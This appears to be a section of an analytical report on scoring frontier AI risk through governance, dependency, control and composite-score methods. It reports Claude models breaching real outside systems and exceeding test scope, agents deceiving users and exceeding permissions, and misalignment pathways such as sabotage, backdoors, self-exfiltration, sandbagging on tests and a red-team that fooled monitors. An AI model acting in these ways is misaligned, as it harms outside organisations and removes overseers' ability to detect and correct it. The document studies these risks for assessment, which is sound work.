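A company's governance is different from a country's ability to oversee AI. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by an international organisation based in Beijing, examines the readiness of 24 countries in six dimensions:

- laws, regulators and other institutions
- the technical ability to test models and limit their risks
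- disclosure, incident reporting and independent checks on compliance
- watching for risks and responding when something goes wrong
- responsibility for agents, open models and supply chains
- cooperation with other countries, training and public participation

The six dimensions contain 22 secondary indicators, which are based on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. Assessors place a country in tier S (the highest), A, B, C or D for each indicator. They start with the requirements for S and work down until they reach a tier the country qualifies for. They don't add up the answers, so a country can't make up for a missing key arrangement with minor ones.

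The assessors also credit a country with implementation only if it has records of enforcement, incident response or exercises, so adopting a rule isn't enough. SaferAI's study has no equivalent requirement, because it covers only what companies have written in their frameworks. The national assessment depends on public records, so a government that acts without publishing anything may look less prepared than it is.

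The World Internet Conference treats tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". The results, with institutional facts as of 31 August 2026, are strongest for making standards and watching for risks:

| Area | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two thirds |
| Independent verification and compliance review | More than 40% |
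| Incident response and recovery | About 40% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Risk mitigation and control of deployment | About a fifth |

The organisation publishes no total scores or rankings for countries. High-income countries are better prepared overall, but the sample includes only three low- or lower-middle-income countries, too few to say much about that group.

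A developer can be poorly run in a well-regulated place. The Future of Life Institute describes the European Union as a leader in AI safety regulation but ranked Mistral, the top European company, last in its index. Conversely, the institute says Z.ai's rating largely reflects China's regulatory environment rather than the company's own leadership on safety. To judge how Z.ai would behave under weaker rules, a scorer would have to separate the two.

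Company conduct can also raise a country's result, because the World Internet Conference counts actions by businesses, including their transparency reports, as part of national readiness. A scorer who added a national result to a company's governance score could therefore count the same report twice. A national result also applies only to that country. Anthropic's board and reporting rules are the same wherever people use its models, but the authorities that could investigate an incident or restrict a model differ by country.

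## Scoring dependency

A government can order a dangerous model offline, but this may cause harm if hospitals, banks or armies can't work without it. A dependency score estimates how hard it would be to do without a model, whether it becomes unavailable because of a government order, an outage or its developer's bankruptcy. The main AI ratings don't measure dependency, but bank supervisors have scored something similar for more than a decade.

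### Reach, reliance, substitutability and supplier dependence

People use the word "dependency" for four things. Reach is the number of people and systems that use a model. Reliance is how much of their work would stop or get worse without it. Substitutability is how quickly and cheaply they could replace it. Supplier dependence is the developer's own need for chips, cloud computing and capital.

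How much people use a model and how hard it is to replace can vary separately. A student may use a chatbot every day but be able to switch to another in minutes. An ambulance service may use a model for only one step in handling calls, yet have no other system approved for that step.

Most adoption figures measure how many people use AI. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that more than half the population used AI in some countries, while adoption probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Such figures count someone who asks for recipes the same as a nurse who checks doses, and they don't show how many people use the same model.

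### How dependency leads to severe harm

When many organizations use the same model, one fault can make them all fail at once. Suppose ten hospitals each use a different model, and each model has an independent 1% chance of failing on a given day. The chance that all ten fail together is one in 10^20. If the hospitals all use the same model, the chance is 1%. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but a hospital can send its patients to the other nine if only its own model fails. Real models may share a cloud provider or training data, so using different ones may give less protection than in this example.

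A faulty model is hard to withdraw when its users rely on it heavily and can't easily replace it. An operator who discovers the fault must choose between some wrong answers and no service, and may keep the model running for weeks while looking for a replacement. The same problem could arise if a developer found that its model was sabotaging some of its work. The obvious response would be to switch the model off, but every critical service built on it would be a reason to delay.

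People may also lose the skills they need to take over the model's work. This makes an outage worse and the model harder to withdraw, and the operator may not notice the loss until the model is gone.

Supplier dependence has a less direct effect. A chip shortage or failed funding round could make a developer cut back or end a service, but the harm would depend on how much users relied on that service.

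### The Basel Committee's score for banks

The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, scores how much damage a large bank's failure would do to the world's financial system and economy. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* gives five categories, each with a weight of 20%:

| Category | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims and liabilities across borders |
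| Interconnectedness | Assets and liabilities within the financial system; securities outstanding |
| Substitutability and infrastructure | Client assets in custody; payments; underwriting; trading volume |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives; assets that are hard to value; securities held for trading or sale |

For each indicator, the bank's score is its share of the total for all banks in the sample:

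indicator score = 10,000 × bank's amount / sample total.

A bank with 3% of the total for an indicator gets 300 points on that indicator. The committee averages the indicators within each category, with lower weights for underwriting and trading volume, and then averages the five categories. A bank with 130 points or more must hold extra capital, and the amount rises with the score.

The Basel Committee caps the substitutability category at 500 points. In 2013 it found that this category affected the scores of banks dominant in payments, underwriting and custody more than it had intended. Its 2019 rules illustrate this with a hypothetical bank that holds 20% of all client assets in custody and handles 5% of payments and 0.1% of underwriting. The bank's average for substitutability is 837, which the cap reduces to 500, and its overall score is 283.

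Without the cap, the same bank would have scored 350, which would have moved it up a band and raised its extra capital requirement from 1.5% to 2% of its risk-weighted assets.

In 2017, the Basel Committee proposed removing the cap but kept it as a temporary solution, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The committee still applies it. According to *Custodians could face higher Basel G-Sib surcharges*, removing it would affect BNY Mellon, Citigroup, JP Morgan and State Street most.

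Several features of the score would suit AI. It measures the impact of a failure separately from its likelihood. It covers a whole banking group, just as an AI score should cover a base model and all the products built on it. It also depends on disclosure. The committee expects banks with exposures above €200 billion to publish their indicators, and an AI scorer would need similar figures from developers and their large customers.

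The cap corrects an imbalance in the bank score, but it would work badly for AI because it would hide the differences that matter most. A score of 500 points corresponds to an average share of 5%, so a model used by 10% of critical services would get the same score as one used by 60%.

Market share does not measure how much society relies on AI overall. If every hospital doubled its reliance on AI, each model's share could stay the same while society became much more vulnerable. Market share is also an indirect measure of how hard a model is to replace, since a model with few users may be the only one approved for a particular job.

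### Switching costs at the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense was in that position in early 2026. Anthropic's Claude had, until shortly before then, been the only large language model publicly known to run on its classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Staff used it mainly to summarise large amounts of intelligence.

Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It designated the company a supply chain risk and in March gave itself six months to remove Claude.

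A source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on those networks, told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple, but changing everything around it was much slower. Staff had to disconnect each integration separately, and any replacement had to pass security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. She also worried that people who had learned to spot Claude's mistakes would miss the different mistakes a new model would make.

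In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported.

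The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, estimated that by September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's products, including everything on Maven, Palantir's system for analysing military data (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department had planned to finish by the end of August but missed that date because Claude was part of several systems, according to the Korean news report *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The BBC reported on 5 October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

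Some smaller companies acted much faster. Within days of the ban, ten defence start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had pulled back from using Claude for defence work and begun replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Because Claude was easier to replace in some settings than in others, dependency, like control, needs a separate score for each deployment.

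The Pentagon case shows how much disruption a planned switch causes, but not how much a sudden loss would cause. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the transition took. The department could therefore keep using Claude while it prepared the alternatives. *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) describes reports that the department used Claude in military operations after the order to phase it out. If Claude had become unavailable in March, its users would have had to work without it or use whatever the department could approve quickly.

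The months of work needed to replace Claude don't prove that the replacements were worse. Michael said that military users of Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster. He led the department's side of the dispute, so his account isn't neutral, but he also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of which side was right. A customer that relies on one model would have the same problem if that model fell behind its rivals.

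An early withdrawal, such as the suspension of Fable 5 in June, may cause less disruption because few customers have had time to build the model into their systems.

### Skill loss in colonoscopy

The most direct evidence on skill loss comes from medicine, and it is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues. They examined four centres in Poland that had introduced software to mark possible polyps during colonoscopies. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one growth that can turn into cancer.

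The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so a change in the patients or a seasonal effect could explain some of the fall.

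A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after use of similar software. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
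| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point after adjustment for differences between patients. Experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their original odds (interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with the Polish estimate of 0.69. A loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely in the Norwegian setting, but a smaller loss is still possible.

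The Norwegian trial followed the same doctors through all three stages, which is an advantage, but some did few examinations after the software was removed, including three of the less experienced doctors, who each did 25 or fewer. The two studies also used different measures. Neither tested a frontier model, and doctors who use an image detector still handle the instrument and look at the screen themselves. Someone who hands a whole task to an AI agent gets less practice, so the loss of skill could be greater, but these studies can't show whether it is.

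The safest conclusion for a scorer is that people's skills need testing after a model has been in use for some time. In Poland, the later detection rate was 79% of the earlier one. If the fall was real, a hospital that based its emergency plan on the earlier rate would have overestimated what its doctors could do alone.

### Four measurable indicators

Four indicators would cover the main routes from dependency to harm:

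| Indicator | How to measure it | Common error |
|---|---|---|
| Share of critical services using one model | Services that would stop or become unsafe without the model, as a share of all critical services, weighted by people served | Counting services that use it only for minor tasks |
| Tested time to switch | Hours from the start of a drill until a replacement passes the service's own checks | Stopping the clock when the new model first answers |
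| Fallback capacity | Share of normal work that staff can do safely without AI for as long as a switch takes | Assuming that staff have kept their old skills |
| Products on the same base model | Number of critical products that would fail together | Counting different brands as different models |

The first and last indicators measure the danger of a shared failure. Suppose a region has 20 emergency call centres, and 12 of them depend on products from four companies. If all four companies use the same base model, one fault in that model could affect all 12 centres, which serve 60% of the region's population if every centre serves the same number of people. Recording only the name of each centre's product would not reveal this shared dependency.

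Operators can measure switching time and fallback capacity themselves, but they may need suppliers to tell them which base model a product uses. Drills cost money and can disrupt a service, so a hospital could start with one ward or a copy of its records system. A partial drill may miss problems that appear only at full scale, so the operator should state how much of the service the drill covered.

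### Two services with equal reach

Two regional services, A and B, each use an AI model to check 10,000 prescriptions a day for dangerous drug combinations. They serve the same number of people, so they have equal reach. Without the model, pharmacists in either region could check 40% of the prescriptions by hand.

Service A has already tested a second model and can switch in six hours. Service B would need new software connections and approvals, which would take 30 days. If the model disappears, the number of prescriptions that go unchecked is

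daily prescriptions × (1 − fallback capacity) × days to switch.

That gives 1,500 for A and 180,000 for B. A score based on reach would be the same for both, although B would leave 120 times as many prescriptions unchecked.

A scorer could convert switching time to a score on a logarithmic scale like the one for capability, with one hour scoring 0 and one year scoring 10. A would score 2.0 and B 7.2. The Pentagon's switch, which took about seven months from formal notice to the BBC's report, would score 9.4. The scorer would need to note that the department had set itself a six-month timetable and could keep using the old model, so an emergency switch might have been faster.

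Switching time also matters if the model stays online but develops a fault. Suppose it starts giving wrong advice on 1% of prescriptions, and each service keeps using it until a replacement is ready. A would produce 25 wrong answers and B 3,000.

B could turn the model off at once, but avoiding 100 wrong answers a day would leave 6,000 prescriptions unchecked. This would reduce harm only if a wrong answer did more than 60 times as much damage as a missed check. If B trained enough pharmacists to handle 90% of the work, only 1,000 prescriptions a day would go unchecked, and that threshold would fall to 10 times. Better fallback capacity would therefore make it easier to withdraw a faulty model, even if the switch still took 30 days.

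### The developer's own suppliers

The Fault Line, a public tracker of AI companies, gives each developer a fragility score from 0 to 10. The formula is

fragility = compute + cloud + policy + demand + societal impact + talent and governance − resilience.

Each part has two yes-or-no items worth one point each. Under compute, for example, a developer gets one point if it relies on a single chip vendor and another if shortages affect its plans. The demand points are for weak sales and for spending that has run far ahead of adoption. Under resilience, a developer gets credit for measures such as using several cloud providers or signing long-term contracts.

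The score is easy to check because each item needs a public source, and a second version gives less weight to weaker evidence. However, the first six parts can add up to 12 and the tracker caps the total at 10, so a developer with 12 points and no resilience gets the same score as one with 12 points and full resilience. Evidence also expires after 180 days unless a new event confirms it, so a developer's score can fall only because there has been no recent reporting on its chip supplier.

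Only part of the score belongs under dependency. Board disputes and senior staff departures are governance matters, so including them here would count them twice. Societal impact covers harm to other people, such as job losses and misinformation, and has little to do with whether the developer can keep its service running. Compute, cloud and demand are the most useful parts, along with any resilience measures that address them.

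A developer's fragility should be kept separate from users' dependency on it. A fragile developer may cause little harm by failing if its products are easy to replace, while a stable developer's failure could be disastrous if thousands of services had no alternative. Fragility is closer to the likelihood of failure, which the Basel Committee deliberately leaves out of its score.

### Importance and danger

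One objection is that dependency measures a model's importance rather than its danger. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be dangerous even if no company relied on it. Meanwhile, a reliable model that saves lives in thousands of hospitals could get a bad score because those hospitals depend on it.

The objection is right that a high dependency score doesn't, on its own, mean that a model is likely to fail or hurt anyone, and that it has little bearing on how much help an attacker could get. But dependency does affect how much harm a failure would do and how quickly people could stop it. Engineers likewise protect and monitor a city's only reservoir more carefully than one of ten, because losing it would be worse.

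A poor dependency score also doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people should use the model. Service B could cut its switching time from 30 days to six hours by preparing and testing a second model, without giving up the first or losing users.

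## How control, governance and dependency change the risk from a capability

A tested backup limits the harm from a faulty model, and stronger control and governance make harm less likely. These effects multiply, so a scorer who looks at each factor alone can badly underestimate the risk.

### The causal chain

For one threat path over a set period, such as a year,

risk = chance of an attempt × chance the model makes it succeed × chance safeguards fail × harm.

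The second term assumes that the attacker gets the model's full help, and the third is the chance that the safeguards fail to prevent this. The attempted attack may also come from the model itself, if it is running as an agent and starts working against its developer.

Capability mainly affects whether an attempt succeeds, and control mainly affects whether the safeguards fail. Governance determines whether staff apply the safeguards and keep them on. Dependency affects how much harm a failure causes, because it influences how quickly users can withdraw the model and how many services the failure reaches.

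Suppose power companies use a model to run their control software, and an attacker might hijack it with instructions hidden in a document. The chance of a serious attempt this year is 50%. A hijacked model would have a 20% chance of causing a blackout, and the safeguards have a 5% chance of failing. A blackout costs $100 million a day and lasts 10 days, because the companies need that long to restore service without the model. The expected loss this year is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 × $1 billion, or $5 million.

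| Situation | Chance safeguards fail | Harm from a blackout | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | $1 billion | $5 million |
| Safeguards off for a tenth of requests | 14.5% | $1 billion | $14.5 million |
| 30 days to restore service | 5% | $3 billion | $15 million |
| Both problems | 14.5% | $3 billion | $43.5 million |

Each problem roughly triples the loss, and together they multiply it by almost nine, although the model's capability stays the same. The 14.5% assumes that the attacker hits the unprotected tenth only by chance. An attacker who knew where the gap was would use it every time, raising the expected loss to $100 million even with a 10-day recovery.

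Anthropic had a gap of this kind from May 2025 to April 2026, when its classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. During that time, testers could still have given the classifiers on the public product an excellent score. The danger may have been limited because contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, which lowers the chance of an attempt to get such help. Even so, Anthropic later raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

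Developers can also become dependent on their own models. Anthropic uses Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If the company came to distrust one of these models, switching it off would slow its own engineers, possibly including those investigating the problem.

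### Layered safeguards and common causes

Developers usually rely on more than one safeguard. A harmful request may have to get past the model's training, a filter and a monitor. If each safeguard fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

A common-cause failure is one event or weakness that defeats several safeguards at once, such as a wrong setting that disables them all. Suppose this happens 2% of the time, and the layers fail independently the rest of the time. The chance that all three fail is then

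0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.021, or about 2.1%.

That is roughly twenty times the figure for independent layers. Testing each layer alone would probably not reveal the problem, because each layer's failure rate would rise only from 10% to 11.8%, a difference that a hundred trials could easily miss.

The common cause also changes which improvements are worth paying for:

| Safeguards | All layers fail, no common cause | All layers fail, 2% common cause |
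|---|---|---|
| Three layers | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Three layers, each failing half as often | 0.01% | 2.0% |
| A fourth layer with the same weakness | 0.01% | 2.0% |
| A fourth layer without that weakness | 0.01% | 0.2% |

Adding another layer of the same kind barely reduces the risk, while adding one that the common cause can't affect cuts it by about 90%. Halving the common cause to 1% would cut the risk by about half. A scorer should therefore look for whatever the layers share, such as a base model, a contractor, a set of permissions or a manager who can turn them all off.

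Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. A design with three layers of protection appears to meet this goal, but it fails to do so if a single cause disables all three layers.

Four incidents in Anthropic's cyber testing show how this can happen. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four to evaluations built by the same partner. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards of released versions, which is standard for such tests.

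The mistaken belief that the test was sealed weakened several layers of protection at once. It made running without the cyber safeguards seem acceptable and gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of an exercise. Nobody was watching closely enough to correct the mistake. One incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

Fixing the network alone would not have solved the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security but also two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A separate AISI test supports this diagnosis. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, again with the cyber safeguards off, and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment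 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

Those 9 runs imply that Mythos 5's trained conduct was a weak safeguard when testers had removed the others. But because the task called for hacking and the released model's safeguards were missing, the runs don't show that the model misbehaves in a fifth of its ordinary work.

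### How capability affects control

The causal chain is harder to use because a model's capability can affect how well its safeguards work. If a new model doubles the chance that an attempt succeeds and the safeguards work as well as before, the risk doubles. If the model is also harder to monitor and the safeguards fail twice as often, the risk quadruples. If the model is instead a good enough monitor to halve the safeguards' failure rate, the risk stays the same. Evidence from 2026 supports both possibilities.

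More capable models are harder to test. By February, models had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company's case on automated research rested on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, attributes the drop in confidence to the saturation of the company's best task-based tests.

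Anthropic has since tried a harder test, CoBench, which uses past technical problems from inside the company. Model 2 correctly diagnosed 62.8% of them, and Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July, though METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low. Two well-informed assessors therefore disagreed about whether a model had crossed a threshold meant to trigger precautions.

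Safeguards can also improve more slowly than the models they are meant to control. In its April assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models, and concluded that it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low.

Capable models can also do oversight work that people could not. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, which would have taken one person working full-time more than 75 years at one minute per transcript. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

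AI reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's earlier search, which also used an AI agent, missed the set of transcripts that contained the January incident. A reviewer trained in the same way as the model it checks may share that model's blind spots, which would be another common cause. Anthropic partly avoids this by using the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 to monitor internal use of newer models. The older models are less likely to share a recent fault but less able to follow what a stronger model is doing.

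A control score from an earlier model is weak evidence of how well the same safeguards would control a much more capable successor. Testers have to measure the safeguards again with the new model, both as the monitored system and as a possible monitor.

### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic has tried to combine these factors in an explicit argument, known as a safety case. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the company's pilot for Claude Opus 4, which took six months. The usual approach was to argue separately that a model was incapable of serious harm, that it was aligned, or that controls would contain it. Anthropic's Bowman found this inadequate because current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things" when nobody monitors them. The pilot combined evidence on capability, behaviour, and detection and response for each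 route to catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, extends this method to Mythos 5 and Model 2 as they stood on 15 July. Its section on misalignment concerns a model that deliberately works against its developer or another organisation, not one that makes honest mistakes. Anthropic considers eight pathways:

- withholding effort on safety research
- sabotaging particular safety research
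- planting backdoors in code to help later models
- poisoning the training data of later models
- copying itself out and operating on its own
- running secretly inside the company
- undermining research at other AI developers
- undermining decisions in major governments

Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds: known, unknown and pervasive, and unknown and context-dependent. Pervasive misalignment would appear across a wide range of situations, so training and tests should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind,

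risk = chance it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm left unmitigated.

This is close to the general causal chain, except that the model's own misalignment takes the place of an attacker. Eight claims support the conclusion that the total is low. For each claim, the right-hand column shows what would follow if it were wrong.

| Anthropic's claim | Consequence if it is false |
|---|---|
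| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Clean tests and logs lose most of their value, which undermines claims 2 to 6 |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Safety from known faults depends on claim 5 |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Safety from it depends on claim 6, one of the weakest |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Safety from it depends on claim 5 |
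| 5. Anthropic would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Claims 2 and 4 have to hold without help |
| 6. Anthropic would be somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment | Little changes as long as claim 3 holds |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | The other claims may hold for the eight pathways, but the total risk could still be high |
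| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | The conclusion covers only misalignment that arises by accident |

Claim 1, which concerns covert capabilities, matters most because Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. A covert capability is an ability to deliberately undermine oversight without being detected. Months of internal use without observed serious sabotage are good evidence that models are not attempting it if they lack this ability, but models that have it could have committed sabotage that nobody noticed.

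Anthropic's evidence for claim 1 is that models do badly at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning and at disguising their actions. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests behind these results and underperform. The objection is sound, though it would apply to almost any behavioural evidence. thezvi thinks claim 1 is probably true for now and takes some reassurance from evidence that doesn't depend only on behaviour.

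Claim 5 depends heavily on claim 1. For most internal threats, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would make many attempts, many of them visible to monitors, and that the monitors would catch at least one and staff would then stop the harm. If a monitor has a 30% chance of catching each of ten independent attempts, it misses all ten only 2.8% of the time. But if there is also a 10% chance that the model can evade the monitor every time, the chance of missing all ten rises to 12.5%. Because that ability would defeat the monitor on every attempt, the chance of missing them all stays above 10% however many attempts the model makes.

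Claims 3 and 6 are linked in a similar way. As thezvi points out, pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about would already have escaped detection, so staff would be unlikely to mitigate it. Suppose pervasive misalignment has a 1% chance of occurring and mitigation normally fails 40% of the time. Multiplying these gives a 0.4% chance of both. If whatever hid the misalignment also makes mitigation fail 90% of the time, the chance of both is 0.9%.

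thezvi also rejects claim 7. Anthropic knew the eight pathways in advance and prepared for them, so its success against them may not carry over to a danger it did not think of. Anthropic could reply that no assessor can list every danger, which is true, but it would support a less confident total rather than a claim that the list is sufficient.

Anthropic states four main limitations of the argument:

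- Covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, which threatens claim 1.
- Capabilities and behaviour may change suddenly as models grow, so experience with earlier models, which supports claim 3, may be a poor guide.
- Models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which weakens the alignment tests behind claims 3 and 4.
- Context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, which threatens claims 4 and 5.

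Anthropic raised its overall rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". In its later assessment of Fable 5.1, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the cyber incidents. In August, it had suggested that its arguments would probably still support "very low". That suggestion is hard to reconcile with claim 8, which rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low" rather than "very low", since the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. thezvi would lean towards "medium" but notes that Anthropic doesn't strictly define any of these terms.

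Governance affects how much weight an outsider can give the argument. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an external review of the report but had not done so. METR did review the misalignment section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could redact or veto what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Such a review can find gaps in the reasoning but cannot establish that the monitors work as Anthropic describes.

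### METR's means, motive and opportunity

METR examined the same danger from outside and across several companies. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It looked for the conditions for a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings, which fall under means, motive and opportunity:

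| Condition | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what could the agents do? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, companies' accounts of internal use | They could finish projects that take experts days or weeks if the results were cheap to check, but were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating opponents |
| Motive: would they attempt harm? | Real incidents, cheating in tests, incentives created by training | They routinely deceived users or exceeded their permissions on hard tasks, but METR knew of no extreme action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
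| Opportunity: could an attempt get past the safeguards? | Details of monitoring systems, experiments on written reasoning, an attack on Anthropic's monitors | Monitors caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied and an attacker could disable or fool them |

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

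METR's conclusion is easier to check than a rating of "low", because it specifies an event, its scale and the response that would stop it. It also covers models in internal use, where a test before public release may come too late. But it does not estimate how likely a rogue deployment is or how much harm it would do, so it can't replace an assessment of the whole causal chain.

The limit on large rogue deployments also depends on governance and dependency. A company won't start an active investigation until someone suspects a problem, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident. In a high-priority shutdown, the company has to stop using models that much of its work may depend on. If either response is slow, a deployment that METR would expect the company to defeat could last much longer.

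METR's attack on Anthropic's monitors shows how closely control depends on capability. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside the company playing the part of a misaligned model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they could have read the private notes in which the researcher planned it.

Current models need written reasoning to work through hard problems, so monitors can read their planning on such problems. METR therefore judged that disabling or fooling the monitors would be very hard for them. A future model that could do the same planning without writing it down would be more capable of an attack, and the monitors would lose their best evidence of one. That change would raise two terms in the causal chain, even if Anthropic's safeguards stayed the same.

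## Combining the factors into one score

The rule for combining the four factor scores into one determines how much a good result on one factor can make up for a bad result on another. Specialists in composite indicators call this compensation. An average allows a lot of compensation, while a gate allows none.

### Three models with the same average

Suppose a scorer rates three hypothetical models from 0 to 10 on each factor, with higher numbers worse:

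| Model | Capability | Control weakness | Governance weakness | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Q | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| R | 3 | 8 | 8 | 1 |

P is a powerful model from a careful developer, and many services rely on it. R comes from a careless developer and has poor safeguards, but it can do little harm and its users could easily replace it. Q is middling in every respect. All three average 5.0, although few people would say that they pose the same risk. The common merging rules disagree about which is worst:

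| Rule | P | Q | R | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | Tie |
| Average, weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 4.6 | P |
| Average, weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.6 | R |
| Geometric mean | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 | Q |
| Worst factor | 9 | 5 | 8 | P |
| Gate: control and governance weakness no higher than 7 | Pass | Pass | Fail | R |

Each of the three models ranks worst under at least one rule, so a scorer who chose the rule after seeing the scores could rank any of them last.

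### Weighted averages

A weighted average multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The weights sum to 1. If capability gets 0.4 and the other factors get 0.2 each, P's score is

0.4 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.8.

A scorer who worries more about careless developers might give control and governance a weight of 0.3 each, and capability and dependency 0.2 each. P then falls to 4.5 and R rises to 5.6, which reverses their ranking.

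Most people would read the weight of 0.4 as a statement that capability is twice as important as control. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, prove that weights in such an average are something else: rates of exchange. To make up for one extra point on factor j, a model has to improve on factor r by

weight of j / weight of r

points. With weights of 0.4 and 0.2, a two-point improvement in control cancels one extra point of capability. The rate is the same everywhere on the scale. A developer whose model went from 9 to 10 on capability, the most dangerous level, would need no more extra control than one whose model went from 2 to 3.

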